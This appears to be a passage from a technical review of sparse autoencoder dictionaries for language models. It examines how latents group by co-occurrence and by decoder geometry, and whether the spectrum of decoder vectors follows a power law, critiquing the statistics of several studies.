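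These labels describe what the lobes respond to, but they are not evidence about geometry. The lobes came from co-occurrence in a corpus that mixes code, papers and chats, so it is not surprising that they match those sources. A corpus of poems and recipes might have produced different lobes from the same dictionary. Code also takes up a large part of the dictionary itself. Google PAIR, a research group that mapped 16,384 Gemma Scope latents, noticed that many concern programming and suggested that this reflects the training data.

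The first evidence about geometry came from Li and colleagues, who used t-SNE to place the decoder vectors on a flat map and coloured each point by its lobe. The colours formed large, mostly continuous regions. Since t-SNE had no information about the lobes, this suggests a real connection between the directions of features and which ones fire together. But t-SNE is designed mainly to keep close neighbours together, so the sizes of its clumps and the gaps between them can be misleading. It can also produce clumps from noise, and its maps change with its settings.

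Such maps can also miss groups. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) describes SAEs trained on two models of gene activity in single cells. Maps of the decoder vectors made with UMAP, a method similar to t-SNE, were shapeless clouds, but a network linking latents that were active together contained distinct communities.

### Two tests of the match

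Li and colleagues also measured the match in two ways that do not depend on a flat map. In the first test, they ran spectral clustering a second time, with the cosine similarity of decoder vectors as the affinity. Each latent then had two labels, a lobe from co-occurrence and a cluster from geometry. The mutual information of the two labelings $U$ and $V$ measures how much we learn about a latent's cluster from its lobe:

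$$I(U,V) = \sum_{u,v} p(u,v)\,\log\frac{p(u,v)}{p(u)\,p(v)}$$

Here $p(u,v)$ is the share of latents in lobe $u$ and cluster $v$. Even unrelated labelings have some mutual information by chance, especially if there are many groups. The adjusted mutual information (AMI) corrects for this:

$$\text{AMI} = \frac{I(U,V) - \mathbb{E}[I]}{\tfrac{1}{2}\big(H(U)+H(V)\big) - \mathbb{E}[I]}$$

Here $\mathbb{E}[I]$ is the average mutual information between random labelings with the same group sizes. $H$ is the entropy of a labeling, which is the most information any other labeling could provide about it. The AMI is 1 if the labelings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. For comparison, the researchers shuffled the geometric labels many times and recomputed the AMI.

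The second test used logistic regression to predict a latent's lobe from its decoder vector $d_i$. Logistic regression finds a direction $w$ and an offset $b$ that make $w \cdot d_i + b$ positive for one lobe and negative for the other, as far as possible. Li and colleagues fitted it on 80% of the latents and tested it on the other 20%. They reported balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracies for each lobe, so always guessing the larger lobe does no better than chance. As a baseline, they replaced the decoder vectors with random unit vectors and kept the lobe labels.

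Lobes based on phi matched the geometry best in both tests. Their AMI was 954 standard deviations above the shuffled labels, and their balanced accuracy was 74 standard deviations above the random vectors.

### How strong is the match?

These numbers measure how confidently we can rule out chance, not how closely the lobes match the geometry. With thousands of latents, even a weak match scores far above chance. A dictionary of a million latents with the same AMI would score about 58,000 standard deviations above chance, because the spread of the shuffled scores is inversely proportional to the number of latents.

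Li and colleagues report the AMI and the accuracy only in plots, whose axes give a rough idea of the values. The AMI axis has its last tick at 0.06 and ends before 0.08. The accuracy axis runs from around 0.5 to somewhat above 0.8. Chance accuracy is 0.5 for two lobes and 0.33 for three, so the tests must have used two lobes.

We can also estimate the AMI from the 954 standard deviations. For two divisions of 16,384 latents into equal halves, shuffling produces scores with a standard deviation of about 0.00006, and 954 times that is about 0.06, which agrees with the axis. An AMI of 0.06 means the two divisions put about 64% of latents on matching sides, compared with 50% by chance. If we counted matching latents instead of computing the AMI, the same result would be only about 37 standard deviations above chance.

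Changing the number of clusters does not make the match close. A plot of all five measures goes up to around a thousand clusters, and the last tick on its AMI axis is 0.2.

Logistic regression did better, probably classifying about 80% of latents correctly. This makes sense because clustering by cosine finds the most prominent groups in the geometry, whereas logistic regression finds the direction that best separates the lobes. The dictionary seems to contain a direction that distinguishes code from prose, but the lobes are not its main geometric division.

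A classifier can also reach 80% accuracy when individual latents are only very slightly similar. For example, we could take two lobes of random vectors in 2,304 dimensions and shift every vector in the first lobe by 1/48 along one particular direction, and every vector in the second by −1/48. A random vector's coordinate in that direction has a standard deviation of 1/48, so a classifier that knew the direction would be right 84% of the time. But the average cosine between two members of the same lobe would be only 1/2304, or about 0.0004, and individual cosines would vary around it with a standard deviation of 0.02, so we could not detect the similarity by comparing two latents from the same lobe.

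The single-cell study, *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, compared cosines between latents in the same co-activation module with cosines between latents in different modules, and the averages differed by only 0.075 standard deviations. A gap this small doesn't rule out lobes. In the imaginary dictionary above, the gap would be about 0.04 standard deviations, and a classifier could still identify the right lobe for most latents. The two studies may have found similar structure and measured it differently.

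### Close neighbours

The link is easier to see among latents that are unusually close together. Li and colleagues found each latent's nearest neighbours by cosine similarity and computed phi for each pair. These pairs tended to have higher phi than pairs drawn at random, and the pattern was clearer at layer 12 than at layer 0. This test does not use clustering, so it avoids having to choose $k$ or force every latent into a group.

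Leask and colleagues found a similar relation between the latents of two GPT-2 SAEs, one with 768 latents and the other with 1,536. Among pairs with a decoder cosine above 0.5, the cosine explained 87% of the variation in how similarly the two latents activated. So two latents with very similar decoder vectors usually fire on similar inputs. However, each pair had one latent from each SAE, and these can be two copies of the same latent. The sparsity penalty discourages such copies within one dictionary.

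Latents with similar uses can have decoder vectors that are far apart. In *From Token Lists to Graph Motifs*, Fernandez-Boullon, Magarinos-Docampo and Perez-Robles (2026) described each latent of a GPT-2 Small SAE by a small network of the tokens that appear near its strongest activations. Grouping latents by the similarity of these networks produced families for punctuation, for languages and scripts, and for code-like templates, which grouping by decoder cosine did not recover. The experiment was a proof of concept on an artificial corpus, and it compared the tokens around each latent's activations, not whether latents fire in the same block. Still, it gives a reason to doubt that decoder vectors capture everything two latents have in common.

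### What the comparisons rule out

Shuffled labels and random vectors are both weak null models because they destroy every connection between a latent's direction and its use. Beating them shows that some connection exists, but that connection may have nothing to do with meaning.

An alternative explanation is that logistic regression could predict a latent's lobe partly by predicting how often the latent fires. In their appendix, Li and colleagues sorted latents from most to least frequent and measured how far each decoder vector lies along the directions in which the model's activations vary most. The rarest third tended to lie more in those directions, so a decoder vector carries some information about how often its latent fires. That information would help predict the lobe if one lobe contains more rare latents than the other. Phi corrects for chance overlap, but it does not guarantee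 that the lobes have the same mix of rare and frequent latents.

A stricter test would shuffle lobe labels only among latents that fire about equally often. If the true labels still did much better than the shuffled ones, firing frequency could not explain the result. The topics of the lobes make it unlikely that frequency explains everything, but without this test we can't tell how much of the 80% accuracy depends on frequency.

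### Would similar latents fire together anyway?

A more serious objection is that the SAE itself links direction to firing. Latent $i$ fires when $w_i \cdot x + b_i$ exceeds a threshold, where $w_i$ is its encoder vector, $b_i$ its bias and $x$ the activation vector. Two latents with similar encoder vectors will therefore tend to fire on the same inputs, whatever the inputs are. For example, if two latents each fire on one in 400 unstructured random activation vectors and their encoder vectors have a cosine of 0.3, they will fire together about ten times as often as independent latents would.

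This matters for the lobes if encoder vectors resemble decoder vectors, and there is reason to expect they often do. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (2026) gives the ideal linear encoder for any fixed set of active latents. When the decoder vectors in the set are perpendicular, the ideal encoder vectors are the same as the decoder vectors. If encoder and decoder vectors are similar, latents with similar directions would fire together partly by construction, and we would find some match between co-occurrence and geometry even if the model did not organise its concepts in any way.

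The random-vector baseline can't rule out this objection, because Li and colleagues kept the lobes from the real SAE and replaced only the decoder vectors. This broke the pairing between each latent's encoder and decoder, so the real dictionary would beat the baseline even if the pairing were the whole explanation.

But similar decoder vectors do not *have* to come with similar encoder vectors. If two active latents have decoder vectors $d_i$ and $d_j$ with cosine $c$, the formula in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* gives the ideal encoder vector for $i$ as

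$$w_i = \frac{d_i - c\,d_j}{1 - c^2}$$

and likewise for $j$. The subtraction keeps each latent from responding to the other's contribution. It also makes the cosine between the two encoder vectors $-c$, so a decoder cosine of 0.5 would go with an encoder cosine of −0.5. A real SAE has one encoder for all combinations of active latents and can't be ideal for each of them, but training could still push the encoders of neighbouring latents apart.

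Firing also depends on how the SAE selects its active latents. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) reports that a TopK SAE can learn an accurate decoder vector for a known feature while the corresponding latent almost never fires, because other latents are usually selected instead. The Gemma Scope SAEs give each latent its own threshold, so their latents do not compete directly in this way. Comparing encoder vectors within and between lobes would be a first step towards measuring how much of the match comes from the encoder.

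### Shared documents and shared tokens

The best reply to the objection is that Li and colleagues counted co-occurrences within blocks of 256 tokens. Encoder overlap makes latents fire on the same token, but a lobe can contain latents that never fire on the same token. For example, the latents for import statements and closing brackets can end up in the same lobe without having similar encoder vectors. The lobes also correspond to kinds of document, such as code, dialogue and scientific papers, which fits this reply.

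However, counting by block does not exclude shared tokens, because two latents that fire on the same token also fire in the same block. In the example with random activations and an encoder cosine of 0.3, phi would be about 0.023 counting by token and still about 0.016 counting by block. With 200,000 blocks, the sampling error of phi is about 0.002, so an effect of this size would be clearly detectable.

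Encoder overlap can also make latents fire in the same documents on *different* tokens. Suppose the activation vectors of all tokens in a piece of code share a component, perhaps one that marks the text as code. Latents whose encoder vectors point along this component will be closer to their thresholds throughout the document, so they will fire in the same blocks more often, even if each needs a different token to push it over its threshold. The lobes would then reflect a direction that code tokens share in the model, but they would not show that the model had arranged its individual code features near one another.

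Cosine similarity and phi were less closely related at layer 0, where many latents respond to a single token, than at later layers. Encoder overlap can occur at every layer, so this difference is some evidence that the match depends on information about the surrounding text, which the model adds to the activations after layer 0. The difference does not show whether that information is spread over many separate features or comes from a few broad components like the one for code.

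The experiment could exclude shared tokens by counting latent $i$ only in the first block of a passage and latent $j$ only in the third. It could also measure the effect of encoder overlap alone by feeding the same SAE with random activation vectors that vary as much in each direction as the real ones, and recomputing the lobes. Running the analysis on an untrained model would be a related control.

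Conversely, firing together can affect geometry. In toy models, *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) found that an SAE with the wrong L0 mixes correlated features into the same latents, which makes its decoder vectors less perpendicular. If that happened in Gemma Scope, features that occur together in text could have similar decoder vectors in the dictionary without having similar directions in the model. Clarke and colleagues note that Gemma Scope includes layer 12 SAEs of the same width with L0 values from 22 to 445, so it would be easy to check whether the match between lobes and geometry changes with L0.

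## What smaller groups appear inside a dictionary?

A lobe contains thousands of latents, so a latent's lobe indicates little more than the kind of document it responds to. Before Li and colleagues described lobes, researchers had already looked at much smaller groups, at first by drawing maps and picking out clusters by eye. Later methods form the groups automatically. Depending on the method, the latents in a group have similar directions, lie in the same low-dimensional subspace, or fire on the same text.

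### The first maps

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues pooled the decoder vectors from their three dictionaries for a one-layer language model and plotted them in two dimensions with UMAP. Latents for base64 formed one tight cluster, latents for Arabic script formed another, and there were many more for other specific contexts.

In 2024, Templeton and colleagues explored neighbourhoods in their three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet, using the cosine similarity of decoder vectors to measure closeness. One map is centred on a latent for immunology. Latents for weakened immune systems and the diseases that cause them are at the top. One side runs from specific illnesses such as colds and flu, through immune responses, to the organs involved. The other side runs from antibodies and other microscopic parts of the immune system to techniques such as vaccination. A separate cluster at the bottom is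 about legal and social immunity. Its latents share a word with the medical ones but little subject matter, so a shared word may be enough to bring latents fairly close together.

Latents further from the Golden Gate Bridge latent are less closely related to it. The nearest include latents for other places in San Francisco, such as the Presidio park. Latents for Lake Tahoe and Yosemite are further away, followed by those for tourist destinations elsewhere, such as the Isle of Skye. The neighbourhood of a latent for inner conflict has no clean clusters, but latents for balancing trade-offs are closer to those for legal conflict than to those for guilt and emotional struggle.

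Templeton and colleagues chose these neighbourhoods as illustrations. The maps show that a dictionary can contain groups that make sense to people, but they don't show how many latents have such neighbours.

### Feature splitting

Where a narrow dictionary has one broad latent, a wider one often has a group of more specific latents with similar decoder vectors. Bricken and colleagues call this feature splitting.

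In Bricken and colleagues' narrowest dictionary, a single base64 latent seems to fire on every token of a base64 string. The three base64 latents in the next dictionary together cover the same strings. The digit latent raises the probability that a digit comes next much less than the letter latent does, which Bricken and colleagues attribute to the tokenizer. It would have merged two adjacent digits into a single token, so a one-digit token is never followed by another digit.

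The third latent was harder to explain. It responded strongly to the token "ICAgICAg", which is base64 for six spaces, so the researchers decoded the strings on which it fired most. These decoded to ordinary text, while the top strings for the other two latents did not. The researchers had not known to look for this distinction before the latent split.

Split latents can also have different effects on the model's predictions. The narrowest dictionary has a latent that responds to the word "the" in mathematical prose and makes words like "denominator" and "theorem" more likely to come next. In the widest of the three, a latent for "the" in machine learning text promotes "dataset" and "classifier", and one for "the" in abstract algebra promotes "quotient" and "subgroup".

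To trace such splits, Bricken and colleagues compared when latents fire rather than where their decoder vectors point. Let $T_i$ be the set of tokens on which latent $i$ fires. Their masked cosine similarity is

$$m_{ij} = \max_{T \in \{T_i,\,T_j\}} \frac{\sum_{t \in T} f_i(t)\,f_j(t)}{\sqrt{\sum_{t \in T} f_i(t)^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_{t \in T} f_j(t)^2}}$$

and they linked two latents if it was above about 0.4. Taking the larger of the two values makes it possible to link a narrow latent to a broad one. If the narrow latent fires on a tenth of the broad one's tokens, always at the same strength, the similarity is only 0.32 over the broad latent's tokens but 1 over the narrow latent's. The resulting graph was not a tree. Latents merged as well as split from one dictionary to the next, so a specific latent could descend from two broader ones. That fits the later finding by Leask and colleagues that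 latents in wide dictionaries are often combinations of latents from narrower ones.

Templeton and colleagues saw splitting at a much larger scale. A San Francisco latent in their smallest dictionary corresponds to two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. The three dictionaries have about 1.0, 2.7 and 12 million live latents, so San Francisco latents make up roughly the same share of each. This is only one example, but it suggests that the extra latents did not go disproportionately to this topic.

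Widening a dictionary can also add missing concepts. The two larger dictionaries have a group of earthquake latents near the Golden Gate Bridge latent, but the smallest has nothing similar there. Templeton and colleagues found that a concept was more likely than not to have its own latent if its frequency in the training text was at least about one divided by the number of live latents. For the largest dictionary, that threshold is about one mention in 12 million tokens.

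A concept may be missing from a map only because it is too rare to have its own latent in the dictionary. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of them. The model's activations can still identify such a concept through a combination of other latents. For example, a latent for large cities that are not capitals and another for New York State would together identify New York City.

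### Groups that fire on the same tokens

Clarke and colleagues looked for groups without using decoder vectors at all. They used the following procedure:

1. Run text through the model and record which latents fire on each token. For GPT-2 Small, they counted only activations above 1.5.
2. Compute the Jaccard measure for each pair of latents, with tokens in place of blocks.
3. Draw a graph in which each latent is a node and each Jaccard value is the strength of a link.
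4. Remove the weakest links, and adjust the cut-off until the largest connected group has at most 200 latents.
5. Collect text on which a group's latents fire, and use principal component analysis to plot how their activations vary together.

Most latents were not grouped with any others. One of the groups, from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, responds to expressions of quantity and includes latents for "some of" and "all of". Both fire on phrases with meanings in between. From "many of" to "almost all of", the "some of" latent weakens and the "all of" latent strengthens, so the two activations together represent a quantity that neither represents alone.

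A group of latents in GPT-2 Small separates the "how" in "how are you?" from the "how" in "you don't realise how tough this is". Several of these latents fire when the meaning is unclear. Clarke and colleagues suggest that researchers could use such groups to measure a model's uncertainty about what a word means.

Groups were smaller and less common in wider dictionaries. Latents also fired together less often, but some of that decline would be expected by chance. In GPT-2 Small, the number of active latents per token levels off at around 30 as the dictionary widens, so the average latent fires less often and has fewer chances to fire with another. Clarke and colleagues allowed for this by comparing how often each pair fired together with the rate expected if the latents were independent. Pairs that fired together more often than expected also became less common.

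The limit of 200 and the use of connected groups both affect the results. Two latents can be in the same group without firing together if a chain of other latents connects them. Jaccard also tends to separate broad latents from narrow ones. If a narrow latent fires on 1,000 of a broad latent's 10,000 tokens, their Jaccard value is 0.1, even though the masked cosine similarity could be 1.

*Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes a method designed for such hierarchies, applied to SAEs trained on vectors that each represent a whole text. The method adjusts co-occurrence for how often each latent fires, removes weak links, and keeps a spanning tree, which connects the latents without loops. It then directs each remaining link from the more frequent latent to the less frequent one, and finds "feature families" by starting from latents with no parent and following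 the links. The children in a family fire with their parent but rarely with one another, so a search for groups in which every pair fires together would miss them. A graph without loops can't show a broad latent that splits in two and a finer latent that descends from both halves, and Bricken and colleagues found that splits and merges do occur together.

The study of single-cell models, *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, links latents by pointwise mutual information:

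$$\text{PMI}(i,j) = \log_2 \frac{P(i,j)}{P(i)\,P(j)}$$

Here $P(i,j)$ is the share of positions at which both latents are active. A PMI of 3 means they are active together eight times as often as they would be if they were independent. The study keeps a link only if shuffled data would produce a PMI that high with a probability below 0.001. This is less arbitrary than a limit on group size, but in a dictionary of 16,384 independent latents, about 134,000 pairs would still pass by chance. The Leiden algorithm then divides the graph into communities with many internal links, so a few chance links don't automatically merge two groups.

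Groups also depend on the length of text within which latents count as co-occurring. *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2026) counts co-occurrence within sentences and finds that the graph matches the chapters of a textbook and, within one region, even four sections on the respiratory system. The method does not use chapter labels, but latents about the lungs will fire in the same sentences if the text discusses lungs in one place, so the match may reflect the book's organisation more than the model's.

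A group of latents that fire together in one set of phrases may not do so in another, even if the wording differs only slightly. In *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026), adding an adjective to a noun sometimes switched off many of the latents that were active on the noun alone. If each latent stood for a property of the noun, a compatible adjective should add latents and leave the others on.

### Groups that lie in the same subspace

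The decoder vectors in a tight K-means cluster must point in similar directions. k-subspace clustering only requires a group's vectors to lie near the same line, plane or higher-dimensional flat space through the origin, so two perpendicular or opposite vectors can be in the same group.

Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, applied this to the 16,384 decoder vectors of a Gemma Scope SAE for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B:

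1. To get starting directions that are spread out, pick a decoder vector and subtract from every other vector the part that lies along it. Pick the longest remainder and repeat.
2. Assign each decoder vector $d_i$ to the subspace that contains the largest share of its squared length. If the columns of $U_c$ are perpendicular unit vectors spanning subspace $c$, this share is $\lVert U_c^\top d_i \rVert^2$.
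3. Refit each subspace to the main directions of its members.
4. Repeat the last two steps until the groups settle.

Levinson ran the procedure with 512 groups, averaging 32 latents each, and with 768 groups, averaging 21. Levinson wanted to find groups whose combined activations fill out a triangle or a similar figure with more corners, because a model could represent a mixture of possibilities as a position inside such a figure. Thirteen groups, with 4 to 26 latents each, looked promising enough to examine further.

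The latents in these groups are less alike than those in the neighbourhood maps. In one group of 26, nine latents have automatic descriptions that mention quotation or dialogue, but others concern warranty terms, taxes and medical research. A group of six has latents for code, conversational phrases, religious practices and charities. Levinson tentatively interprets this group as distinguishing first, second and third person. If that is right, the latents' individual topics reveal little about what they have in common.

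The latents in some groups may also have nothing in common, because small groups always look low-dimensional. A three-dimensional subspace can contain 75% of the total squared length of four perpendicular decoder vectors, whatever their latents respond to, but only 12% for 26 such vectors. Levinson therefore divided the latents at random into groups of the same sizes. Only three random groups passed the same geometric screening, compared with 13 real ones, which suggests that the clustering found more structure than chance would produce.

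Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* uses groups of related latents to look for concepts that a model represents as a curve or surface rather than a single direction. The company, which studies the internal workings of AI models, recorded which latents fired on Llama 3.1 8B's activations, grouped the latents by statistical dependence, and examined the space that each group spans. One such curve represents temperature. A latent for cold weather fires at one end and a latent for extreme heat fires at the other, so neither describes the whole curve.

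Latents at opposite ends of a curve may almost never fire on the same token, and the Jaccard measure can't distinguish this from having no relation. Suppose two latents each fire on one token in 400. If they were independent, they would fire together about 13 times in 2 million tokens, and their Jaccard value would be 0.001. If they never fired together, it would be 0. Finding no joint firings where 13 were expected would be good evidence that one latent tends not to fire when the other does, but a graph that keeps only high Jaccard values would leave out the link in both cases. Clarke and colleagues found many pairs that fired together much less often than chance would predict.

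### Groups that overlap

Topological graphs allow a latent to be in several groups, whereas the clustering methods put each latent in exactly one. To build a graph, the analyst chooses a measure of distance between latents and covers the dictionary with overlapping sets of nearby latents. Each set becomes a node, and two nodes are linked if their sets share a latent. To compare texts, the analyst can colour the nodes by how active their latents are on each text.

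For an SAE that OpenAI trained on GPT-2 Small, one such graph has a long arm. Latents at its tip respond to general ideas, those further in respond to actions, and those further still respond mostly to specific people and organisations. A clustering algorithm would have cut this gradual change into separate groups. But the nodes also contain unrelated latents, such as ones for sport and video games, and the analysts selected the latents that fit the pattern. We would need to compare the arm with one from a graph of shuffled data before drawing strong conclusions from it.

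### Where the methods agree

Two latents can belong together by one method and have nothing in common by another.

| Method | Latents belong together if | Can they be perpendicular? | Can they never fire on the same token? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neighbourhood maps (Templeton and colleagues) | Their decoder vectors have a high cosine similarity | No | Yes |
| Token co-occurrence graphs (Clarke and colleagues) | They often fire on the same tokens, or a chain of such latents connects them | Yes | Only through a chain |
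| k-subspace clustering (Levinson) | Their decoder vectors lie near the same subspace | Yes | Yes |
| Topological graphs | They are close by the analyst's chosen distance | Depends on the distance | Depends on the distance |

*Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (2024) links latents from different layers of GPT-2 using measures other than the cosine similarity of their decoder vectors, then groups them into communities with the Leiden algorithm. In one community, an early latent fires on "evidence" in several contexts, while a later one fires mainly on evidence in court. In each community the paper illustrates, latents from the same layer had decoder cosine similarities of at least 0.75, far above what random vectors would have. This is the clearest agreement between communities and decoder similarity, but these are selected examples, so agreement may be weaker elsewhere.

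Fernandez-Boullon and colleagues found weaker agreement. Their token networks recovered families of latents that clustering by decoder cosine missed, but counting the tokens around each latent's strongest activations worked even better. Purity, the share of latents that belong to the most common family in their cluster, was 0.85 for the counts and 0.76 for the networks. The token counts therefore captured most of what the decoder vectors missed.

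Closely aligned latents tend to have similar uses, and methods based on either direction or firing should find them. Latents that work together but have different directions, such as those along the temperature curve, are easier to find from firing patterns or subspaces. Latents that don't form a cluster in a neighbourhood map may therefore still be related.

### Do the groups affect the model?

Testing whether the model uses a group requires changing the model's activations. Templeton and colleagues did this with single latents. When they set the Golden Gate Bridge latent to ten times its maximum activation, Claude began to identify itself as the bridge. This shows that the latent affects the model's output, but not that neighbouring latents have related effects.

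*Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (2025) claims a causal role for groups of latents that activate together. Levinson tested subspace groups, with random groups as a control. For each group, Levinson labelled the corners of the fitted triangle or other figure by the kind of text found there, then pushed the model's activations towards one corner while it generated text. A second language model judged whether the output matched that corner's label. Levinson reported each group's best result from nine combinations of method and strength.

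Eight of the 13 real groups had corner labels reliable enough for the test, and they scored between 0.12 and 0.42. The three random groups scored between 0.15 and 0.36. Only one real group, the six latents for grammatical person, scored higher than the best random group. It worked best when Levinson steered between the first and third person, while the label for the second person was unreliable. But with eight real groups and three random ones, a real group would have the highest score 73% of the time even if the two kinds did not differ.

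## What shape does the whole cloud of features have?

At the third and largest scale they studied, Li and colleagues compared the whole cloud of decoder vectors with a round cloud drawn from a Gaussian distribution with the same width in every direction. The real cloud is clearly not round. There is weaker evidence for their more specific claim that its widths follow a power law that is steepest in the middle layers.

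### The axes of the cloud

To measure how far the cloud extends in some direction, we can project every decoder vector onto that direction and take the variance of the results. For a unit vector $u$, this variance is $u^\top C u$, where

$$C = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}(d_i-\bar d)(d_i-\bar d)^\top$$

is the covariance matrix of the $m$ decoder vectors and $\bar d$ is their mean. The first principal axis is the direction with the largest variance. The second is the direction with the largest variance among those perpendicular to the first, and so on. These axes are the eigenvectors of $C$, and the variances along them are its eigenvalues $\lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \dots \ge \lambda_n$. The sorted list is the eigenvalue spectrum, and the square root of each eigenvalue is the cloud's width along that axis.

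Every decoder vector has length one, so the eigenvalues add up to 1 if the mean vector is close to zero. A dictionary can then extend further along one axis only by extending less along others. In that case, the sum of the squared eigenvalues also equals the average squared cosine over all pairs of decoder vectors, including each vector paired with itself, so a more uneven spectrum means that pairs are on average further from perpendicular.

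Clouds with different shapes can have similar spectra. Reversing a decoder vector barely changes $C$, so a long axis can come from vectors crowded at one end or from opposite vectors at both ends. In an SAE trained on the image model DINOv2, *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) reports pairs of almost exactly opposite decoder vectors, such as one for white shirts and one for black shirts. A cloud made up of tight clusters can also have equal eigenvalues, as long as the clusters are evenly spread.

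### The spectrum of a round cloud

Even a perfectly round distribution produces unequal eigenvalues when we draw a limited number of points from it. For a direction chosen in advance, the variance of 16,384 random points would typically be within about 1% of its expected value. But we choose the principal axes after seeing the points, by looking for the most extreme variances in a space of 2,304 dimensions, so the variances along them can be further from the expected value.

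To see how extreme they are, put the points into a matrix $X$ with $m = 16{,}384$ rows and $n = 2{,}304$ columns, and let every entry be an independent draw from a standard bell curve. For a fixed unit vector $u$, the length of $Xu$ is about $\sqrt{m} = 128$. Choosing $u$ to make this length as large as possible adds about $\sqrt{n} = 48$, and choosing $u$ to make it as small as possible subtracts about the same amount. Squaring the two lengths and dividing by $m$ gives the largest and smallest eigenvalues as multiples of the mean:

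$$\lambda_\pm = \left(1 \pm \sqrt{n/m}\right)^2 = (1 \pm 0.375)^2, \qquad \lambda_+ \approx 1.89, \quad \lambda_- \approx 0.39$$

These are the edges of the Marchenko–Pastur law, which also describes how densely the eigenvalues fill the range between them:

$$\rho(\lambda) = \frac{\sqrt{(\lambda_+ - \lambda)(\lambda - \lambda_-)}}{2\pi\,(n/m)\,\lambda}$$

Scaling the random vectors to length one makes no practical difference in so many dimensions.

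The largest eigenvalue of a random dictionary is thus almost five times the smallest, which someone expecting a flat line could mistake for structure. But the decline is spread over 2,304 eigenvalues, and according to the law the hundredth is still about 1.70 times the mean, only 10% below the first.

### How uneven are real dictionaries?

In a power law, the eigenvalue at rank $j$ is proportional to $j^{-\alpha}$, so a plot of $\log \lambda_j$ against $\log j$ is a straight line with slope $-\alpha$. Li and colleagues fitted such a line to the 100 largest eigenvalues at each layer of Gemma 2 2B. The slope was −0.24 at layer 0, −0.47 at layer 12 and −0.25 at layer 24. They compare the cloud to a "fractal cucumber" because its width along successive axes shrinks as a power law.

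They left out the other eigenvalues because the smallest ones drop abruptly, which they attribute to the limited number of vectors. This is plausible, since the random cloud's eigenvalues have a lower edge for the same reason. One could check this with Gemma Scope's widest dictionaries, which have about a million vectors. A random cloud of that size would have all its eigenvalues between 0.91 and 1.10 times the mean, so a large drop would need another explanation.

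Peter and Søgaard (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders*, measured the spectrum again. They trained three TopK SAEs, with about 16,000, 32,000 and 65,000 latents, on 50 million tokens of activations from the second layer of Gemma 2 2B. The slopes ranged from −0.54 to −0.72 and were slightly shallower for larger dictionaries.

The last column of the table converts each slope into the share of the total variance along the 100 longest axes, assuming the fitted line continues through all 2,304 eigenvalues. If the real spectrum falls below this line at the end, the share would be somewhat higher.

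| Dictionary | Slope | First eigenvalue ÷ hundredth | First width ÷ hundredth | Variance along 100 longest axes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random vectors | −0.03 | 1.1 | 1.05 | 8% |
| Layer 0 (Li and colleagues) | −0.24 | 3.0 | 1.7 | 9% |
| Layer 24 (Li and colleagues) | −0.25 | 3.2 | 1.8 | 9% |
| Layer 12 (Li and colleagues) | −0.47 | 8.7 | 3.0 | 18% |
| Second layer, shallowest (Peter and Søgaard) | −0.54 | 12 | 3.5 | 22% |
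| Second layer, steepest (Peter and Søgaard) | −0.72 | 28 | 5.2 | 35% |

All of these dictionaries differ clearly from random vectors, but none is close to being confined to a few dimensions. By the fitted line at layer 12, the longest axis is only 18% longer than the second longest. If the line held for the whole spectrum, the root-mean-square cosine between two decoder vectors would be about 0.028, compared with 0.021 for random vectors. Even with Peter and Søgaard's steepest slope, it would take about 270 directions to capture half the variance, although they conclude that a small number of directions capture most of it.

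Other kinds of data have much steeper spectra. For the 60,000 small photographs in the CIFAR-10 collection, *Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model* (2026) reports a slope of −1.29 over the same range of 100 eigenvalues, so the first eigenvalue is about 380 times the hundredth. An exponent of 1 is a natural dividing line because below it, the sum of $j^{-\alpha}$ grows without limit as we add axes, and the first few axes hold a shrinking share of the total. *Investigating Power laws in Deep Representation Learning* (2022) therefore treats exponents up to about 1 as a sign of dense encoding, and all the dictionaries in the table fall in that range.

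*Into the Rabbit Hull* reports the spectrum of a dictionary for DINOv2, a model trained on images instead of text. The spectrum falls more sharply than that of random vectors or of a Grassmannian frame, a set of vectors spread as far apart as possible. The unevenness is therefore not specific to Gemma or to language, although the paper gives no slope to compare with the others.

### Is it a power law?

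A straight line on a log-log plot is weak evidence for a power law, because many other curves look nearly straight over a short range. The 100 eigenvalues span a factor of 100 in rank, but their sizes span less than a factor of ten at layer 12 and only a factor of three at layer 0. The ranks are also unevenly spaced, with the first 10 taking up half of the horizontal axis and the last 50 only 15%.

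Li and colleagues call the power law approximate and give no measure of fit. Peter and Søgaard report that a straight line explains between 91.6% and 92.2% of the variation in their log eigenvalues, and take this as clear support for a power law. But a curve of a different kind could do equally well. Suppose the eigenvalues follow a stretched exponential, $\lambda_j \propto \exp(-c\,j^{\beta})$. With many eigenvalues, the share of variation that a straight line explains is then about

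$$R^2 = \frac{1 + 2\beta}{(1+\beta)^2}$$

whatever the value of $c$. For $\beta = 0.4$, this is 0.918, in the middle of their range.

We could tell the two curves apart by fitting the slope separately around rank 10 and around rank 100. A power law has the same slope at both, whereas the stretched exponential with $\beta = 0.4$ would be 2.5 times as steep at rank 100 as at rank 10. Until someone reports this comparison, the slopes are best read as a summary of how fast the first hundred eigenvalues fall.

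Even a true power law would reveal little about how a language model organises concepts. *Spectral theory of large data with power-law latent features* (2026) notes that such spectra appear in data ranging from neural populations to proteins. It treats the measured variables as mixtures of hidden features whose variances decay as a power law, and derives the resulting spectrum. This prediction can serve as a baseline, and a measured spectrum that departs from it by more than random fluctuation would be evidence of further structure.

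### A bottleneck in the middle layers?

Li and colleagues suggest that the steep slope at layer 12 "may hint" at a bottleneck, where the middle layers compress information into fewer principal components, perhaps to represent high-level abstractions more efficiently. They do not test this conjecture.

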